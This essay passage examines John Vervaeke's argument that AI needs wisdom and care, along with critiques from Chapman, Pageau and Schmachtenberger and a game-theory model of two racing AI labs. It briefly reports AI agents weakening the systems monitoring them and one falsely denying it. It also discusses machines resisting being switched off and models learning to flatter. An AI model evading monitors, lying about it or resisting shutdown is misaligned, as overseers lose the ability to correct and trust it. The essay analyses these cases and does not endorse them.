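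Andrew Conner, who has learned from both Vervaeke and Chapman, compared them in an essay of 17 April 2026, "Is the 'meaning crisis' a real loss?" According to Conner, as quoted in Stokdijk's *A Meaningful Article*, Vervaeke thinks people have lost something essential and need to rebuild it, while Chapman thinks they have lost nothing and have only piled 2,600 years of bad philosophy on top of a way of living that is still there. In a conversation with Conner that month, Chapman gave the example that nobody salting their scrambled eggs has a problem of meaning. He blames the ancient Greeks for the idea that real things must be perfectly definite. Meanings never are, so people who have absorbed this idea conclude that meanings aren't real.

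Chapman also objected to Vervaeke's remedy, a set of practices grouped under dialogue, imagination, mindfulness and embodiment. Chapman thinks they sound like inventions of the axial age, when, on Vervaeke's account, people first felt cut off from the divine. He asked why the practices would work now if they didn't heal that division for the people who invented them. Conner was gentler. He thought the practices could help someone at the right point in life, but that Vervaeke's story fails as a grand account of history.

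Neither critic knew Vervaeke's recent work well, and Chapman had watched about two of the fifty lectures. Vervaeke's definition of the crisis already answers their criticism of the practices. He calls self-deception and despair perennial, and claims only that practices relieve them. In *Meaning Crisis, Atheism, Religion & the Search for Wisdom*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he imagines someone who has just met the love of their life, steps into the street and is killed by a truck. No practice can remove that possibility.

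This answer makes the historical claim harder to defend. If people have always had these problems, Vervaeke has to show that earlier societies handled them better. Societies with monasteries, rituals and a shared worldview also burned heretics and fought religious wars, so their practices did not reliably protect them from self-deception. His argument about AI does not depend on the historical claim, because it requires that the people who build AI lack wisdom, whether or not earlier generations had it.

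### Teaching machines to care

Shawn Coyne, founder of the publishing company Story Grid, offered to turn the video essay into a book for general readers. He and Vervaeke planned *Mentoring the Machines* in four parts, on orientation, origins, thresholds and alignment, beginning in August 2023. In their 2023 announcement, they proposed that people treat AI systems as children to bring up. They preferred to give this job to "the commons", meaning communities whose members look after one another like good neighbours, and did not trust states or markets with it.

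Vervaeke explained what this upbringing would require in a 2024 conversation with the physicist Brian Keating on Into the Impossible. A fire keeps itself going, but it doesn't need things as a paramecium does. A paramecium, which is a single-celled organism, moves towards food and away from poison, so information matters to it. Vervaeke argued that people's care for truth, goodness and beauty grew out of this bodily care, much as the tongue evolved for other purposes and was later used for speech. A machine would therefore need a body it had to look after before it could care about anything. He called embodiment a "threshold" because people can choose whether to cross it.

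A creature can look after itself without caring about what is good, as a wolf does. Vervaeke relies on upbringing to make a machine care, and admits that upbringing isn't guaranteed to work with children. Children are also born ready to bond with their parents and remain weaker than them for years, and a machine might not share either trait. Worse, a machine with real needs would have a reason to resist being switched off, which is one of the things AI safety researchers most want to avoid. Vervaeke thinks relying on programming is no safer, since developers would have to hope that the machine never reorganises itself beyond their control. He may be right, but he has not shown that giving a machine its own interests would make it less dangerous.

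In 2023 and 2024, Vervaeke spoke mostly about what AI might become. He and Coyne planned to describe the stages by which machines could reach consciousness, rationality and wisdom, and he told Keating that machines could "in principle" have every kind of knowing. In May 2025 he turned to existing systems in *What AI Can Never Be* (Vervaeke, 2025). He granted that large language models show forms of general intelligence, but argued that they lack embodiment, care and the knowledge that comes from living in a role or relationship. He was criticizing the current way of building AI, so despite the title, he could still hold that machines of another design might become wise.

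By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Possible proofs, like possible chess games, are too numerous to check one by one, so these systems could find what was relevant without having a body. They could also take good notes and follow a conversation, which Vervaeke had used in 2019 as examples of how hard relevance would be for a machine. His argument now depends much more on care than on intelligence.

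The same year, developers caught AI agents weakening the systems that monitored them, and at least one agent then falsely denied it. These incidents fit the claim that intelligence does not bring wisdom. They are poor evidence about care, because people who care deeply also lie, and a calculator never lies even though it cares about nothing. Misleading a developer is also different from deceiving oneself. An agent that convinced itself it had permission would be closer to self-deception, but the cause might still be training that rewarded it for finishing the job.

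Good behaviour would be more informative. Suppose a model without a body acted well for years in unfamiliar situations, even when it had reason to think nobody was watching. Vervaeke could still deny that it was wise, but people could rely on it, which is what matters for safety.

Vervaeke also claims that unwise people cannot raise wise machines. Language models learn from a wide range of writing, including Plato and the Buddhist scriptures, so their makers' wisdom need not limit them. Vervaeke would answer that reading about wisdom does not make anyone wise. His point is stronger when applied to the people who judge a model's answers during training, because if they reward flattery, the model will learn to flatter. But only a small number of people train the leading models. They could become better judges before Western society as a whole recovers a shared worldview, provided the arms race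 left them time to use their judgement.

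## How Vervaeke's argument spread and how Schmachtenberger answered it

Vervaeke worked out his argument about AI partly in conversation with Jordan Hall. On 16 April 2023, just before he recorded his video essay, he told supporters at a monthly question-and-answer session that Hall had been in Toronto and that the two had walked around for six or seven hours while Vervaeke tried out his ideas. They already had a project in common. In *The Religion That Is Not a Religion*, an earlier episode of The Jim Rutt Show, they had discussed how communities might recover what religion once gave people without asking them to accept a creed.

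This history makes it hard to say who influenced whom. When Hall later discussed AI on The Jim Rutt Show, he proposed "intimate AI" built around an individual's own values, a restored commons and a working priestly class. According to P2P Foundation's *Jordan Hall on AI, the Commons, and the Church*, he also rejected the choice between state and market control, and argued that aligning AI with humanity is impossible by definition. Vervaeke's position is similar. He too distrusts states and markets, and he wants developers to orient machines towards what is true and good instead of towards human wishes.

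### Who took up the argument

Much of the early attention came from friends, who gave Vervaeke a platform but did not necessarily agree with him. Ryan Barton, who runs Vervaeke's foundation and had appeared in the essay, responded to it from a Christian point of view in *A Courageous Response to the Theological Challenge of AI*. In July 2023 Layman Pascal interviewed Vervaeke for The Integral Stage's *Silicon Sages*. The title was Vervaeke's name for machines that would care about truth, recognise how little they knew and help people become wise. That September, Vervaeke (2023) discussed AI, the metacrisis and theology with Hall and the psychologist Gregg Henriques, who each brought their own theory.

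The argument also reached Christian writers. *How Should Christians Respond to AI?* (Spencer, 2023) took up Vervaeke's complaint that people dismiss AI either by calling it one more tool or by insisting that humans have a "secret sauce" no machine could share. The same week, Jonathan Pageau, an Orthodox icon carver who had his own reasons for seeing AI as a religious subject, talked with Hall about AI, gods, angels and demons in *Artificial Intelligence in Biblical Terms* (Pageau, 2023).

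Pageau put his objections directly to Vervaeke in early 2024, on Ken Lowry's channel Climbing Mount Sophia. He blamed greed and, like Schmachtenberger, competition between companies. He pointed to Elon Musk, who had called OpenAI the most dangerous thing in the world and then built a competing model. He also rejected treating machines as children. He argued that what people make can only extend or feed on their own minds, so those who worship AI will really be handing power to whoever owns it.

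The Catholic philosopher D. C. Schindler, who also took part, doubted that anything could be intelligent without first being alive. He worried less about AI alignment than about people adapting themselves to machines. He said psychiatrists had already reinterpreted the mind to fit the available drugs.

Vervaeke accepted much of this but said that some people inside AI companies were listening and were trying to interest their colleagues in making AI wise, though he couldn't name them. He put the chance of success below 70 per cent but well above zero. He also thought companies would come to need wisdom because powerful machines that deceived themselves would make mistakes costing millions.

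Nobody can check the anonymous supporters, and listening to Vervaeke doesn't mean building a model his way. His financial argument is also weaker than it looks. A company that loses money through errors has good reason to make its product reliable, but it can do that by testing the product more thoroughly or limiting what customers use it for, without building a machine that cares about anything. And when its errors harm outsiders, the company may lose nothing.

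In The Great Simplification (2025), Nate Hagens borrowed an argument from Vervaeke that had almost nothing to do with AI. Vervaeke had observed that new parents lose sleep, money and health, and accept this because a child makes their lives more meaningful. Hagens, who expects societies to have less energy and fewer goods, said they would need "the cultural equivalent of having a child". Vervaeke suggested that people might live in communities of about 150 and use modern media to work together on a larger scale, an idea he credited to Hall. He called this doable but not probable, because "Molochian" forces stood in the way. Vervaeke had borrowed that term from the circle, which called the arms-race dynamic Moloch.

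Damiani asked Vervaeke about AI in *The Meaning Crisis*, during an interview of almost three and a half hours. The clearest sign that Vervaeke changed someone's mind on the subject comes from a thread called *Ethics and AI* on the online forum Second Renaissance. One member recommended his work as an unusually deep starting point, though "hardly the final word". A newcomer replied that they had imagined a superintelligence as cold but "supremely rational", and found it more frightening that it might also be biased. This is Vervaeke's point that intelligence does not prevent self-deception. A reader's comment published by Life Itself credits him and Iain McGilchrist with a different lesson, that the loss of a spiritual dimension contributes to the metacrisis. These few comments show that the argument can persuade people, but they are little evidence of how many it has persuaded.

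### Whether wisdom can survive competition

Schmachtenberger gave Vervaeke a more searching answer than any of these readers and hosts. The two met McGilchrist at Merton College, Oxford, in September 2023, on an afternoon when all three happened to be free. They had no agenda and very little prepared, and the organisers describe the result as "incomplete and partial". They talked for more than three hours, mostly about whether people could become wise enough to handle their own technology.

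McGilchrist, a psychiatrist, argues that the brain's left hemisphere attends narrowly to things it can grab and use, while the right takes in the whole. He thinks Western civilisation has let the left dominate. Schmachtenberger blamed this on an arms-race dynamic, which favours cultures that treat people, nature and even religion as means to power. He had never heard a good definition of wisdom that didn't involve restraint, so he thought wise societies would start that race at a disadvantage. He concluded that wisdom has to bind power, and that this requires power.

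McGilchrist suggested that it might be enough to convince about 3 per cent of the world's influential people. Schmachtenberger thought these people might be the hardest to convince, given what they had done to become influential. He also criticised sociologists for studying how traits such as empathy are distributed across a population, when a tiny and psychologically unusual minority makes most of the important decisions.

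Vervaeke replied that people have other motives as strong as the wish to win. He gave three examples:

- **An unfair split.** Most people will take $20 if someone offers it. Many refuse if the others involved are to get $40, even though a refusal leaves everyone with nothing. Vervaeke thinks they care more about living in a just world than about the money.
- **Parenthood.** This is the example that Hagens later borrowed.
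- **Early Christianity.** Christians told people whom Rome treated as nobodies that they were worthy of love, and won over an empire devoted to power and glory.

Vervaeke said that "if we can get people to fall in love again with being", they could escape the logic of competition. He added that powerful people had told him they felt disconnected, and that executives become worse at taking other people's perspectives as they rise. Schmachtenberger warned that some people are good at perspective-taking because they have no real attachments and want to manipulate others. If so, perspective-taking exercises could make a ruthless executive more effective.

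He also objected that Christianity's followers went on to run the Inquisition. Once a faith can move people, he argued, those who want power try to capture it, and a faith that avoids power tends to lose to one that doesn't. Vervaeke agreed, but said that some moral gains had survived the capture. Europeans came to see people other than male citizens as persons, and to regard infanticide with horror.

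This is a fair answer to the worry about capture but a weaker one to the worry about competition. Christianity spread within a single empire and took nearly three centuries to win over an emperor, and Rome kept its legions after it became Christian. Christianity changed what people thought was wrong, but Christian kingdoms still armed against one another for more than a thousand years afterward.

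### A race between two labs

A small numerical model makes the disagreement more precise. Neither man used it, and the numbers are only an illustration. Suppose two AI labs each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Now let *m* stand for the value that a lab places on restraint itself, whatever its rival does. The lab's payoffs are:

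| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab holds back** | 3 + *m* | 1 + *m* |
| **Lab races** | 4 | 2 |

Holding back is the lab's better choice when 3 + *m* is greater than 4 if the rival holds back, and when 1 + *m* is greater than 2 if the rival races. Both conditions are met once *m* exceeds 1. Two labs that both care this much will end the race, so Vervaeke is right that a strong enough attachment to something other than winning can change the outcome.

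But a rival with an *m* of 0 will still race, because 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 1. Suppose the first lab has an *m* of 1.5. It holds back and values the result at 2.5, but only 1 of that is money and market share, while its rival gets 4. Before long it will have less to spend on chips and staff, and most people will be using the rival's model.

The unfair split of money does not settle the matter, because someone who turns down the $20 also stops the others from getting their $40, whereas a lab that holds back against a racing rival raises the rival's payoff from 2 to 4. The same sense of fairness could even push a lab to race, since racing would leave both sides with 2 instead of letting a greedy competitor win. OpenAI's founders had a motive somewhat like this when they set out to counter DeepMind's lead.

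Parenthood is a better example, because parents make sacrifices for years without punishing anyone. It suggests that *m* can be well above 1 for many people. But a lab's sacrifice may fail because another lab races, and parents don't face that problem when their neighbours stay childless.

If a government imposed a penalty greater than 1 for racing, even a lab that placed no value on restraint (an *m* of 0) would do better to hold back. Voters who cared about restraint could demand such a law, and engineers who cared could refuse to work for a lab that raced. Vervaeke's practices might therefore matter even if they never reached the most ruthless executives. But wisdom would then work by being turned into power, as Schmachtenberger said it must.

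The model also assumes that the winner benefits from winning. If winning alone were dangerous enough to be worth less than 3, each lab would prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Trust would then be the main problem. At Oxford, McGilchrist stressed the importance of trust by citing an old Chinese saying that a state can give up its weapons, and even its food, before it can give up trust.

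### Reusing the machinery of religion

About two hours into the conversation, Vervaeke listed what he thought would help, including wisdom, love of virtue and better ways for groups to reason together. Schmachtenberger said that "at an individual level these are good thoughts", but asked how they would come to determine the way companies develop AI or NATO and Russia deal with each other over Ukraine.

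Vervaeke answered that people need to "co-opt and exapt the machinery of religion". To exapt something is to use it for a purpose it did not evolve for. He argued that religions have proved able to change the direction of a whole civilisation, for good or ill. In terms of the two labs, he was looking for something that could raise *m* on both sides.

Vervaeke insisted that he was not founding a religion and called the idea ridiculous. He hoped to create conditions in which one might emerge, as different from Christianity and Buddhism as those were from the religions of the Bronze Age. For the philosophical part of this work, he wants to bring Zen together with Neoplatonism, a late form of Plato's philosophy that influenced Jewish, Christian and Muslim thinkers. He compares the result to the Silk Road, which belonged to no one. A Christian or a Buddhist could travel along it and come home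 with their own faith enriched.

The other part is ecologies of practices, carried on in communities that form networks as the early churches did. One example he gives is Buddhism's eightfold path, which Buddhists picture as a wheel because its parts support one another. People also need more experienced companions, since they can't learn such things from a theory.

Vervaeke's best evidence that practice can change behaviour when argument does not was an experiment on saving for retirement, which he did not name. Researchers gave a group of academics every reason to start saving, and six months later none of them had. The academics then spent time each day imagining their future selves as beloved relatives who needed their care. After another six months they were saving, and those who had practised most regularly and vividly saved most. The result may be sound, but the academics faced no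 competitors, and their saving benefited only themselves.

To illustrate the value of groups, he told The Great Simplification that only 10 per cent of university students solve a certain logic puzzle alone, but 82 per cent solve it when they can talk to one another. The puzzle has a right answer, though, so a student who finds it can show the others why it is right. Rival companies deciding how fast to develop AI have no such answer to find, and they want different things.

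McGilchrist and colleagues disagreed about how much of this was new. McGilchrist doubted that anyone could invent a religion at will, preferred the old traditions, and worried about the "pseudo religious cults" he saw growing up. Schmachtenberger saw a problem of scale. People in a small community know one another and the land they depend on, but a belief system that spreads worldwide tends to become standardised and abstract, and to travel with armies and markets. Yet a local religion could not by itself stop a contest between the United States and China.

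Schmachtenberger said that a religion is inadequate for the world today if it does not help people understand their technology and use it well. Vervaeke agreed enthusiastically, but neither man described a religion that would do this. Schmachtenberger then asked what Vervaeke would do if the Vatican or an education minister called to ask for help. Vervaeke said that communities would have to establish their practices first, because otherwise the existing system would absorb any reform of the schools. That may well be true of schools, but establishing the practices could take a generation, and AI companies release new models every few months.

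A narrower version of the plan might work faster. The few people who know how to build the most advanced models could form a community with its own standards. Molecular biologists did something similar in 1974, when leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined the DNA of different species. The pause held until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year. The biologists did this without a shared religion, but they had much less money at stake than AI companies have now, and their funders could later enforce the rules.

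Shortly before the end, Schmachtenberger asked how people might break the cycles that lead towards futures nobody wants, and start better ones. "We did not answer that question in full," he said, adding that they were out of time.
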